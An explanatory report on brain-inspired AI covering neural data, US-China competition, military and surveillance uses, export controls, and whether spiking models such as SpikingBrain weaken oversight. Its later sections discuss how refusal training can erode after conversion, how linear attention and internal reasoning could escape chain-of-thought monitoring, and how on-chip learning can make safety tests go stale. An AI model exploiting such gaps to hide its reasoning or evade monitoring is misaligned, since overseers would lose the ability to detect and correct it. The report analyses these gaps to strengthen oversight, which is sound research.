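The podcast result supports the pessimists. Two networks with different training goals predicted the brain equally well, so a good prediction does not reveal what the brain is trying to do. But an artificial model is much easier to experiment on than a living brain. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that researchers should locate the mechanisms inside such a model and disturb them to learn which ones make it resemble the brain. Researchers would then need the third approach, interpretability, to get much out of the other two.

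How much the dispute matters for safety depends on how the model is used. A model that only predicts could still clean up noisy recordings before engineers train an image classifier on them. It would be much less useful for finding out why people keep promises, or which of their drives an AI should have. Prediction is also least certain in situations unlike the training data, where safety matters most. The recording times in the roadmap come mostly from tests where the new images closely resembled the old ones.

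The question about the body affects the choice of data. An essay in The Transmitter argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works. If so, scans of people lying still in front of a screen leave out much of what a model would need. Several of the roadmap's proposals already include virtual bodies for this reason.

### Which proposals need data from the national programs

Five of the eight proposals depend on brain recordings or maps: the model of the senses, the two kinds of simulation, training on brain activity, and the search for reward functions. The work on how people think relies more on behavioural experiments. Zador's curriculum needs simulated environments, and interpretability needs access to AI models.

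Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data. But in DANDI, an archive that the US BRAIN Initiative funds, the ten largest datasets account for more than 94 percent of the recording time from single neurons, and most of it comes from zebrafish and mice. Sharing data matters because a model can apply what it learned from some animals to a new one. One model trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match another model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

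The American program best fits the search for reward functions because its cell-type atlases cover the regions below the cortex where Byrnes expects to find the innate drives. The Chinese-led effort to map monkey brains could help with models of the senses, since researchers often use macaque vision as a stand-in for human vision. EBRAINS could support the more detailed models. Testing the use of brain data for alignment requires long recordings of people making moral choices, which none of the three would supply.

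The American program's annual conference in August 2026 included a session on a "BRAIN NeuroAI Roadmap", according to Carnegie Mellon University. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reports that the meeting had better atlases, tools and models to discuss than a decade earlier, but describes the mood as "febrile", partly because of unstable funding. If public funding falls while companies build their own brain models, the most useful recordings may end up privately owned, and outside safety researchers would need permission to use them.

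## The view that the main danger is strategic competition

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang worry more about which country would have a brain-like AI first than about how it would behave. Hannas was the CIA's senior expert on China's published sources before he became lead analyst at CSET, the Georgetown research center where Chang specialises in Chinese science and technology. Since 2020 they have argued, with various co-authors, that the Chinese government backs several routes to general AI at once, some of them through brain science, while American companies put most of their effort into language models. If one of the other routes succeeded, China might gain a lead that no other country could close.

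Hannas and Chang also take accidents and loss of control seriously. The first of three recommendations in their 2021 article is to pay more attention to AI safety. The other two concern the flow of technology to China and the monitoring of Chinese science, and their later reports concentrate on competition.

### How a lead could grow

China's 2017 AI plan aims to give the country a "first-mover advantage". The plan's wording fits the usual business meaning of the phrase, which is winning customers or setting standards before rivals arrive. It also fits Hannas and Chang's broader reading, that a country with good enough AI could use it to develop better AI and pull ahead until nobody could compete. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) called the result an "ever-widening gap".

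Whether a lead can become permanent depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader's systems double in ability every year and a rival follows the same path a year behind. After three years the leader is at 8 times the starting level and the rival at 4, and after six years they are at 64 and 32. The gap grows, but the rival still reaches every level one year later. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. After 21 months the leader has doubled three times, while a rival that started a year later has not yet doubled once. A one-year lead is decisive only if progress accelerates like this, or if the leader uses its advantage to hold the rival back.

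Copying would shrink the lead. Hannas and colleagues also warn of China's "second mover advantage", its skill at finding and using foreign inventions. Hannas and Chang add that theory "cannot be embargoed". These warnings are hard to reconcile with the first one. If a rival can copy every advance within six months, neither China nor the US can stay more than six months ahead. A leader could stay further ahead only by keeping its methods secret. The effect of general AI on the rivalry has had "comparatively less rigorous attention", according to the Washington think tank CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), so estimates of what a lead would be worth are still largely guesswork.

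### What Chinese scientists and officials want

Some of China's leading brain researchers have said they want general AI. In 2016 Zeng Yi and two colleagues wrote that brain-inspired machines should "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". That same year, Mu-ming Poo and five co-authors described "making a general AI" as a grand challenge for the China Brain Project. Hannas and colleagues collected these papers in 2020. The papers tie brain research to general AI more directly than the 2017 plan does, which lists brain-inspired intelligence alongside swarm intelligence and several other areas targeted for breakthroughs.

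Superintelligence is more controversial. At a 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, said that people should "absolutely" build it, because humans evolve too slowly and face challenges they cannot solve alone. He presented this view as different from his colleagues'. Zeng argued that month for AI with "a certain general ability" because a narrow system can fail in situations its makers did not foresee, which is a reason to build adaptable AI but not superintelligence.

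China's official aims are less clear. Jamestown Foundation (2025) calls general AI a "top-priority project" for the Communist Party. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards it. The same passage promotes large models and their use in industry. "Explore" is a much weaker commitment than the numerical targets China tends to set for what it wants soon. In 2025, for instance, Beijing's city government planned to have some 10,000 intelligent robots at work by 2027.

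Others doubt that China is racing to general AI at all. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The German think tank MERICS reports that Chinese policymakers value AI in robots and vehicles for economic growth and military power, and "possibly" as a way to general AI. The evidence suggests strong interest among Chinese scientists and broad but less urgent interest within the government.

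### The survey of 49 researchers

CSET's figures for how many Chinese scientists expect brain-inspired AI to succeed come from an online survey conducted between January and March 2020. Hannas and colleagues invited 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists in AI or neuroscience. They asked whether brain-inspired research would "lead to artificial general intelligence", which they defined as "human-equivalent intelligence or better", and about the general level of concern in China over AI safety.

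| Answer | 24 specialists | 25 generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will lead to general AI | 83% | 64% |
| No concern in China about AI safety | 33% | 12% |
| Moderate concern | 63% | 80% |
| Significant concern | 4% | 8% |

Overall, 36 of the 49 respondents (74 percent) expected this route to lead to general AI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, but this sample was not random. Only 5.8 percent of those invited gave complete answers, and the reminders went out during the Chinese New Year holiday as COVID-19 was spreading. People who believe in a field may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

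The question about general AI had no deadline. Of those who expected it, 63 percent thought it was more than ten years away, and the specialists were more cautious about timing than the generalists. In answer to another question, about 84 percent thought brain-inspired AI would have more impact than competing approaches over the following five years. By the end of that period, in early 2025, language models rather than brain-inspired AI had transformed the field.

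Hannas and colleagues concluded that specialists were less concerned about safety, but the survey question was about how concerned people in China were, not how concerned the respondents were themselves. A worried specialist who thought the country complacent would have answered "no concern". Ninety-six percent of respondents wanted international agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe.

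### How much effort is behind the plans

Research on brain-inspired AI in China did grow. Hannas and colleagues counted 8 Chinese-language journal papers on it in 2010 and 112 in 2019. Jennifer Wang, a neuroscientist who assessed the program for them, found a committed core of researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, but also some provincial institutes that "were happy to take the extra funding" and continue their existing work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began one of the main brain-mapping projects in 2012, with a budget of 600 million yuan over ten years. The American neuroscientist Christof Koch told CSET that by 2020 it had produced "only modest new scientific insights".

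By 2025 the case for a separate Chinese route rested partly on a review of papers about the weaknesses of language models. Of the 24 papers that Hannas and colleagues highlighted, only three have "brain-inspired" in the title, and two of those are from Zeng's laboratory. Many of the others are about understanding or improving language models, which laboratories everywhere are working on.

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full account of what it spends on reaching general AI. The Washington Times (2025) reports a rough estimate by Hannas that 30 to 40 percent of that spending may go to alternatives to large models. He based the estimate on the number of funding items in official documents for 2024 and 2025.

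A share of items can differ greatly from a share of spending. If a ministry funded six language-model projects at 100 million yuan each and four alternatives at 10 million each, the alternatives would make up 40 percent of the items but only about 6 percent of the spending. Hannas's category is also wider than brain-inspired AI, and his estimate leaves out companies, which do much of China's work on language models. In 2022 he and his colleagues wrote that approaches using large amounts of data and computing power were "the main focus of resources and attention" in China, as elsewhere. Hannas, Chang and Chou still say in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that large models take a significant part of China's AI investment.

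Modest funding could matter if it led to a breakthrough. Hannas and colleagues compare the alternative approaches with solar panels, which the Chinese government backed early and of which China now makes at least three-quarters of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked when China entered the industry and only had to be made cheaper. Nobody yet knows whether a brain-inspired route to general AI works.

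### Language models and the case for another route

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues argued that language models had no "reasoning engine", and they saw no theoretical reason why learning to predict text should produce one. They thought that o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems in steps, improved results without solving the underlying problem. Zhu Songchun similarly said that large models lack the ability to reason mathematically, and he compared China's progress on them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

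The results of 2026 contradict this. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. The same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) described how one of the company's models, with no human input, had found the core of a faster method for solving a famous logic problem. The method disproved a hypothesis that many other results depended on. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI.

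Developers also train these systems with rewards, but o1 was an early model trained this way, and Hannas and colleagues expected its limits to remain. However the newer models work internally, developers reached this level of reasoning without copying the brain's structure. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) still listed "limited reasoning ability" among the faults of language models.

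Their other criticisms have held up better. A system that can prove theorems may still be unable to fold laundry, or to keep learning for years without losing old skills. Many of the Chinese scientists they quote think that AI must act in the world to become general, which is the idea behind embodied AI.

However, embodied AI can use language models, so better language models would help it as well. Poo says that a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot", and a 2023 guideline from China's industry ministry calls for humanoid robots whose "brain" is a large AI model.

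The results weaken the claim that the US is neglecting the most important path to general AI. Competition is still a concern, because Chinese companies also build language models, and a race to general AI could be just as dangerous if it didn't draw on brain research.

### Built-in values and Party control

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China's leaders have a political reason to prefer Zhu's value-driven AI. Large language models are hard to censor because nobody can fully inspect how they work. Hannas and colleagues argue that an AI with the Party's values built in would stay within acceptable limits and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". The Jamestown Foundation likewise expects that success would tie general AI to the Party's system of government.

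Their main example is in Wuhan, where an institute with Zhu as chief scientist is developing a "large-scale social simulator". It models a society of millions of virtual people so that officials can test a policy and see its likely long-term effects. Zhu has said that its uses include "monitoring population flow" in large cities. A related simulator at Tsinghua University models the spread of inflammatory messages. Hannas and colleagues expect the Wuhan system to reflect the Party's values and to become more intelligent as it learns from the people it helps govern.

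The danger of surveillance is plain and does not depend on general AI, because a simulator that predicted protests fairly well would be useful to the police even if it could do nothing else. The claim about the leaders' motives is more speculative. Zhu's own explanation is that people trust one another when they share values, and that AI needs values before anyone can rely on it in important work. He also wants AI to set its own tasks, which a censor would probably not want. A chatbot with a filter may say something forbidden, but an AI that set its own tasks could also decide for itself what the Party's values require.

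### Military interest

Chinese military researchers have been interested in general AI since at least 2018, when academics at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences called for more research into general AI and superintelligence for use in weapons. The academy is a partner in the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, which Beijing's city government set up in 2018 to make the city a world center for neuroscience and brain-inspired computing. These are signs of interest and access to research, but they do not establish that the army has a brain-inspired weapon.

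Brain-inspired chips are attractive for small drones, which cannot carry large batteries and whose radio links an enemy can jam. A chip that recognised vehicles on very little power would let a drone work without sending video to a distant computer. Brain mapping also has military uses. Wang points out that software for tracing a nerve fibre through thousands of images could help analysts follow objects in satellite and surveillance pictures.

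Human-machine teaming, in which a person and an AI system share a task, has drawn more attention. The Washington Times describes a presentation to American officials in which the CSET analysts said that China wanted to improve teaming by linking brains directly to computers. Ming Dong, who heads a brain research center at Tianjin University, has predicted "a blend of human and computer without barriers".

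For now, military control by thought faces considerable barriers. In 2017 a Chinese team reported what was then the fastest brain-computer interface using electrodes on the scalp, at 6.3 bits per second. Ordinary speech conveys about 39 bits per second, so a soldier could have given a drone orders much faster by talking than by using such a device. Later devices are faster, and implants can be faster still, but implants require brain surgery, which few healthy soldiers would need to do their jobs. In the near term, a scalp sensor that warns a commander when a pilot is exhausted seems a more practical military use.

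Other armed forces are interested in the same technology. Bijan and Saied Tadayon, whose American company develops brain-inspired image recognition, told The Washington Times that a Chinese official offered them $30 million in 2018 for a fifth of the company if they moved its headquarters to China. They refused, partly because they feared that the Chinese military would use their work. The company has since taken on projects with more than $2 million in funding from the US Air Force.

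### Sanctions and export controls

The US has restricted some of this trade. In November 2018 the Commerce Department listed brain-computer interfaces among the emerging technologies whose export it might control. In December 2021 it limited exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, accusing them of supporting the military with biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". In March 2025 it placed similar limits on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang founded and which works on brain emulation as well as language models.

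Controls on ordinary AI chips may have affected brain research more. The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and The Washington Times reports that this forced Chinese researchers to consider other kinds of AI system. The Tadayon brothers say their software does not need the restricted chips. The controls, which were meant to slow China's work on language models, may therefore have strengthened the case for brain-inspired AI.

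Governments can restrict the transfer of chips more easily than the transfer of ideas. American defence agencies paid for some of Zhu's research in California before he moved to Beijing in 2020, and most work on spiking networks appears in open journals. Hannas and Chang want new centres to monitor informal transfers of technology, including legal ones where national security is at risk. This monitoring might catch the sale of a company or a specialised device, but it would do little to stop the spread of a published algorithm.

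China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). None of the reported categories is specific to brain technology, and it is unclear whether the full list includes neuromorphic chips or brain-computer interfaces. A brain-inspired system could still fall under the rules as an AI model. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, an exemption that would cover much of the academic work described so far.

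### Whether warnings of a race make AI less safe

CSET's language about an AI race has changed since 2020. That year, Hannas and colleagues wrote that they had found "no provocation" for one. They proposed international safeguards and advised the US to identify Chinese scientists who cared about safety and could influence their government. In 2021 Hannas and Chang similarly urged governments and scientists to draw China into "a strong safeguards regime". By May 2025 Hannas and colleagues were describing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language model had surprised American rivals, as confirmation that the two countries were in a race. Their main recommendations that year were to watch China more closely and to support more approaches to general AI. CSET also reproduces Hannas's advice in Newsweek that "we need to work quickly and smartly."

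Fear of losing can make developers less careful. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to test a new system properly. If it believes it is nine months ahead of its rival, it can run the tests and still be first. If someone persuades it that the lead is only three months, it may skip them. The rival then sees it speeding up and does the same. Hannas and colleagues came close to this reasoning in 2022, when they warned that "overcaution" could give a competitor the advantage.

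If the race were real, keeping quiet about it would not be safer, and bad information could be worse than none. A reliable account of Chinese progress might show the laboratory in the example that it had nine months after all. This is the best argument for the monitoring service that Hannas and colleagues propose, which would need only about a dozen people to begin with. But their draft list of warning signs includes AI safety research, along with hacking and the disappearance of leading scientists from public view. Laboratories that work on more capable systems tend to study how to control them, so safety research may be an accurate sign. If analysts treated it as evidence of a threat, though, Chinese scientists would have a reason to keep quiet about their safety work.

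A warning can also change the other side's plans. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, said in December 2025 that the Chinese government did not seem especially focused on general AI, and that dangerous outcomes were "very possible" if that changed. American officials who keep announcing a race could help persuade Beijing to join one. No study has measured how much such announcements have influenced Beijing, or whether CSET's reports have made any laboratory less careful.

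### The talks of 2026

The two governments began to discuss safeguards. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

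US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker than the November 2024 understanding, in which both governments stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

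Even a written promise of human involvement would not ensure human control over weapons that use brain technology. China's 2017 plan describes hybrid intelligence as having a human "in the loop", and a soldier connected to a weapon through a brain-computer interface would always be involved in its decisions. But if the software selected which targets he saw and treated a faint brain signal as consent, he would have little control. An agreement would also have to guarantee him enough time to refuse and some source of information other than the machine.

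## Whether spiking models and neuromorphic chips change oversight

Engineers developed most AI oversight methods on ordinary neural networks. SpikingBrain, a family of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a good test of whether those methods also work on spiking ones. Its largest version has 76 billion parameters, while the network in Zhao and colleagues' empathy experiment had about 16,000. SpikingBrain is also much closer to an ordinary language model than its name suggests.

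### Converting a language model

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, did not train their model from nothing. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and converted it in four steps:

1. They changed its attention, the part that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to earlier ones. Qwen compares every token with all those before it, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. In half its layers, SpikingBrain looks back only about 4,000 tokens. In the other half it keeps a running summary of fixed size, a method called linear attention.
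2. They trained the altered model on another 150 billion tokens of text. Training a similar model from scratch typically takes about 10 trillion.
3. They fine-tuned it on 1.15 million examples of general knowledge, dialogue and step-by-step reasoning.
4. They turned the numbers that enter most of its calculations into spikes. This took 128 samples of text and about an hour and a half on one chip.

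The 76-billion-parameter version has 16 copies of some layers, and the copies become specialised during training. It uses only about 12 billion parameters for each token.

The team trained both versions on hundreds of C550 processors from the Chinese company MetaX. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI, not neuromorphic chips.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, into one with 5 billion parameters. Linear attention had made the first version bad at finding details in long texts, so they replaced layers one at a time to see which replacements hurt this ability most. In the nine most sensitive layers, the new model selects blocks of earlier text and reads them exactly. It keeps full attention in the last layer and uses an improved form of linear attention in the other 26.

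The second conversion also took much less computing. The new model was first trained to imitate the original's outputs, and needed only 14 billion tokens before fine-tuning. The whole process took 4,656 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about six days on 32 of them.

### What the spikes do

SpikingBrain's spiking neurons convert each input into a whole number of spikes. In the first version, the rule is:

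threshold = average size of the inputs / 3; spike count = input / threshold, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose a layer receives the inputs 0.2, −0.9, 0.1 and 2.8. Their average absolute value is 1, so the threshold is 0.333.

| Input | Input / threshold | Spike count | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −0.9 | −2.7 | −3 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 8.4 | 8 | 2.67 |

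On a GPU, the model calculates directly with the counts. A neuromorphic chip would encode each count in binary as a short series of spikes and silent steps. The number 8 is 1000 in binary, so it would need one spike and three silent steps.

Pan and colleagues' model keeps little of the leaky neuron that builds up charge over time. They removed the leak because it made large models harder to train, and no charge carries over from one token to the next. The model's spikes encode rounded numbers, and engineers already round the numbers in ordinary models to save memory and energy.

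### Speed, accuracy and energy

The table compares each converted model with the model it came from, except in the second and last rows, which isolate the effect of the spikes.

| Measure | SpikingBrain 1.0 (7 billion) | SpikingBrain 2.0 (5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 74.2 before, 65.8 after | 72.5 before, 69.0 after |
| Average score on several tests (different tests for each model) | 70.0 without spikes, 68.8 with | 63.9 without spikes, 63.5 with |
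| Time to start answering a 1-million-token text | 26.5 times faster | 5 times faster |
| Time to start answering a 4-million-token text | over 100 times faster (extrapolated) | 10.1 times faster |
| Saving from spikes compared with 8-bit arithmetic | 85.2% of energy (theoretical) | 46.5% to 48.1% of power (simulated) |

Both teams measured their speed gains on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The gains come from the new attention mechanism, and the spikes save no time on a GPU. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, changing the attention mechanism cut the wait for an answer to a 128,000-token text from 12.6 seconds to 4.7.

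The best-known energy figure for SpikingBrain, a 97.7 percent saving, is theoretical. An ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition uses about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Pan and colleagues would replace it with additions that use about 0.03 picojoules each. Their inputs average 1.13 spikes, so the replacement would use 1.13 × 0.03, or about 0.034 picojoules. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out the energy needed to control an event-driven chip, and that memory delivers data in blocks, including data for inputs that sent no spike.

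For version 2.0, the team designed a circuit for the spiking calculations and simulated it. At the higher of two speeds, it used 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an ordinary 8-bit circuit. This saving of about 47% is a little over half the earlier estimate for 8-bit arithmetic, and it is better evidence because the simulation includes some of the control circuitry. However, the simulation covers only the multiplication circuit, and neither paper measures the energy a complete SpikingBrain model uses on a physical neuromorphic chip.

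The savings from spiking networks can disappear on ordinary chips. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Deployment Paradox". GPUs work best when they run thousands of identical calculations at the same time, and irregular spikes interrupt that pattern. Chips that suit spiking networks exist, but mostly as research prototypes or in niche products.

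### The largest neuromorphic machines

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, unveiled in August 2025, has more than 2 billion artificial neurons and 100 billion connections on 960 Darwin 3 chips, and uses about 2,000 watts. It has run a brain-like version of a DeepSeek language model on tasks such as logical reasoning, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) also reports preliminary simulations of animal brains. Tsinghua University's earlier Tianjic chip could run spiking and ordinary networks together, and in 2019 it steered a riderless bicycle.

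The previous record-holder was Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons. It has 128 billion connections, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, so it may still have more connections than Darwin Monkey. Intel built it from Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* lists possible uses ranging from scientific simulations to equipment for soldiers and faster medical diagnosis.

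Europe's two main neuromorphic designs, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, both grew within the Human Brain Project. BrainScaleS is at Heidelberg University, according to Physics Today's *a computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain*. The German company SpiNNcloud sells machines based on the newer SpiNNaker2 chip, and its first customers included the Technical University of Munich and the University of Göttingen, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*.

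Sandia also bought one of these machines, which models 175 million neurons on about 175,000 processor cores. Sandia News reports that its first job was to calculate how heat flows through an object. Blocks and Files (2025) reports that the largest current system has more than 10.5 million cores, which could model about 10 billion neurons at the same ratio. Sandia Lab News reports that the chip is 18 times as efficient as a GPU, though such comparisons depend heavily on the task.

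Neuron counts are a poor measure of what these machines can do, partly because the neurons differ in complexity. A Darwin 3 chip can hold up to 2.35 million simple neurons. In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted about 38,000 far more realistic ones on a single neuromorphic chip, which drew as little as 1.98 watts. A machine with a billion neurons that calculates heat flow needs no more oversight than any other computer doing the same job. Darwin Monkey has also run a language model, which matters more for oversight because it raises the same questions as SpikingBrain.

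### Whether safety training survives

Developers fine-tune chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Later training can unintentionally weaken this behavior, so a chatbot converted to a spiking model might keep its knowledge but refuse fewer of these requests.

SpikingBrain 1.0 started from a base model, which Alibaba had trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, so it had little safety training to lose. Any refusals therefore had to come mainly from the new fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues left larger and better alignment training for future work. They advise users to add "robust safety guardrails and local moderation filters", especially on devices outside a data centre.

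Version 2.0 is a better test because it started from a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Pan and colleagues found that this ability "degrades substantially" after conversion unless they fine-tune the model again. Even after general fine-tuning, the converted model scored 68.8 on a test of precise instructions, such as keeping to a word limit, compared with 81.0 for the original. The team blames the limited amount and quality of its fine-tuning data. A later round of fine-tuning included some safety examples.

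Neither paper reports a safety benchmark, so they don't show how many refusals the models kept. Following a word limit and refusing to help with a crime are different behaviors, but developers teach both by fine-tuning, so the loss of one is a reason to check the other.

The spikes themselves are probably not the main danger, since they lowered average scores by about a point or less. But both teams measured this before the models' final fine-tuning, and a small average loss could also hide a large change in the rare answers where refusals matter.

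Researchers could settle this with a simple experiment that gives the same 100 dangerous requests to four models: the original, the original after the same extra training, the converted model without spikes, and the converted model with them. Suppose the models refused 95, 85, 80 and 79 requests, respectively. The extra training would account for ten lost refusals, the new attention mechanism for five and the spikes for one. Developers would then know to repair the safety training rather than change the spikes.

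SpikingBrain models also have trouble with long texts. On a test of finding information in 32,000-token texts, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.6, SpikingBrain 2.0 scored 50.9 and the 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain 1.0 scored 17.2. A model that cannot find a fact in a long document may also lose track of a safety rule near the beginning. SpikingBrain 2.0 can process more than 10 million tokens, but its fine-tuning examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens. Safety tests of that length would cover only a tiny part of the range people could use. Ordinary models that accept very long texts have the same gap.

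### Reading a spiking network

Engineers can inspect SpikingBrain almost as easily as an ordinary model, because they can read every weight and spike count when it runs on a GPU. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for describing a network's activity with a small number of concepts, could in principle use the spike counts in place of an ordinary model's activation values. Pan and colleagues built a display that shows which neurons fire and when, but not what the activity means.

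Linear attention is a bigger obstacle to oversight than the spikes. Full attention gives each earlier word its own weight, so a researcher can look up how strongly the model drew on it. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary that mixes the words together. If two words add 3 and 4 to the same entry, the entry becomes 7, and that total doesn't show how much each word added. Researchers can recover the separate contributions by running the text again and recording each step, but this takes more work. Several ordinary language models also use linear attention, so the difficulty is not specific to brain-inspired AI.

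Networks that work more like nervous tissue would be harder to read. In a leaky spiking network, a researcher has to record each neuron's charge over time as well as its output. Each realistic neuron in BrainFuse follows four linked equations, so 38,000 of them have about 152,000 changing values. On a chip with no central clock, collecting all these values could use much of the energy the chip was meant to save. On analogue machines such as BrainScaleS, two copies of a network may not behave exactly alike, because their circuits differ slightly.

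No published experiment seems to have compared how well researchers can explain a spiking network and an ordinary one with the same abilities. Such an experiment could start with SpikingBrain and Qwen, since many of their weights have a common origin.

### Robustness to noise

Realistic neurons may handle imperfect inputs better than simple ones. Chen and colleagues trained networks of realistic neurons and networks of simple leaky neurons on clean data, then tested them on noisy sounds and degraded images. The realistic neurons generally did better, and lost less accuracy under most kinds of image damage. The team attributes this to the neuron's internal dynamics, which make its response less sensitive to small changes in the input.

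The advantage has drawbacks. When the researchers adjusted the neurons to respond more strongly to their inputs, accuracy on clean data rose but noise did more harm. In one version of the software, training also took about 1.6 times as long as with leaky neurons.

This could make a robot safer by helping its camera work in fog. It is not evidence that spiking networks resist adversarial examples, which, unlike fog, are designed to exploit a network's particular weaknesses. SpikingBrain would not benefit, because its neurons lack these dynamics.

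### Learning after deployment

SpikingBrain's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its thresholds adjust to each input and its running summary changes as it processes text, but both follow rules that the developers can test in advance. In this respect it is no harder to oversee than an ordinary chatbot.

Some neuromorphic chips can change their connections while in use, and Intel designed the original Loihi chip to learn this way. In a common variation on Hebb's rule, a connection also weakens if the sending neuron fires just after the receiving one.

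Suppose a warehouse robot has a neuron that detects people and another that applies the brakes. The connection between them has a strength of 0.9, and the brake neuron fires when its input reaches 0.8. In the safety test, a person steps in front of the robot and it stops. In the warehouse, the robot often bumps into a shelf and brakes, and a worker then comes into view to see what happened. Each time, the brake neuron fires before the person detector, which weakens the connection by 0.02.

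| Shelf bumps since the test | Connection strength | Does seeing a person stop the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | yes |
| 6 | 0.78 | no |

Nothing in the robot is broken, and the learning rule has worked as designed, but the test result is out of date after the sixth bump. The robot brakes normally until then, so the failure comes without warning. Engineers could prevent this by locking the connection or by repeating the test after a set amount of learning. If a company sold a thousand such robots, each would learn from its own warehouse, so a test of one would be weak evidence about the others.

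For now, this problem is mostly limited to small systems. Cheng and colleagues explain that local learning rules worked in shallow networks but struggled to train deep ones, so engineers turned to the methods they use to train ordinary AI. Byrnes's worry about continual learning therefore applies to a possible successor of today's large spiking models. No published study appears to measure how quickly a spiking system's safety test results go out of date as the system learns.

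### Reasoning without written steps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and it doesn't always. Still, it is one of the few ways to notice a bad plan before the model acts on it.

SpikingBrain can still be monitored through its written reasoning. Both versions learned from worked examples that included written reasoning, and Pan and colleagues report that version 2.0 produces explicit reasoning. The short series of pulses that a neuromorphic chip would use each encode only a number, so they are not hidden reasoning.

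A different design could do much more of its reasoning internally. In many brain-inspired networks, activity loops back and keeps changing before the network gives an answer. A delivery robot with such a network might compare ten routes this way before setting off. Its makers could see which route it took, but not which others it had compared or why it had ruled them out. They would have to work this out from the neurons' activity, using interpretability methods that nobody has yet shown to work on large spiking networks.

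The makers could require the robot to report its plan in words before it moves. But a separate part of the network might produce the report without access to the real reasons. A developer should therefore have another working way to monitor the system before giving up written reasoning to save time or energy. Non-spiking networks can also reason without writing out their steps, so a safety rule should cover the loss of written reasoning in any design.

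### Counting SpikingBrain's training compute

Some AI laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing for serious risks.

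Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.56 × 10^23 |
| Conversion to SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | 150 billion | 0.063 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | about 7.6 × 10^23 |

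The total is about 7.6 percent of the EU threshold. Fine-tuning adds at most about 4 × 10^20 operations, too few to affect the result.

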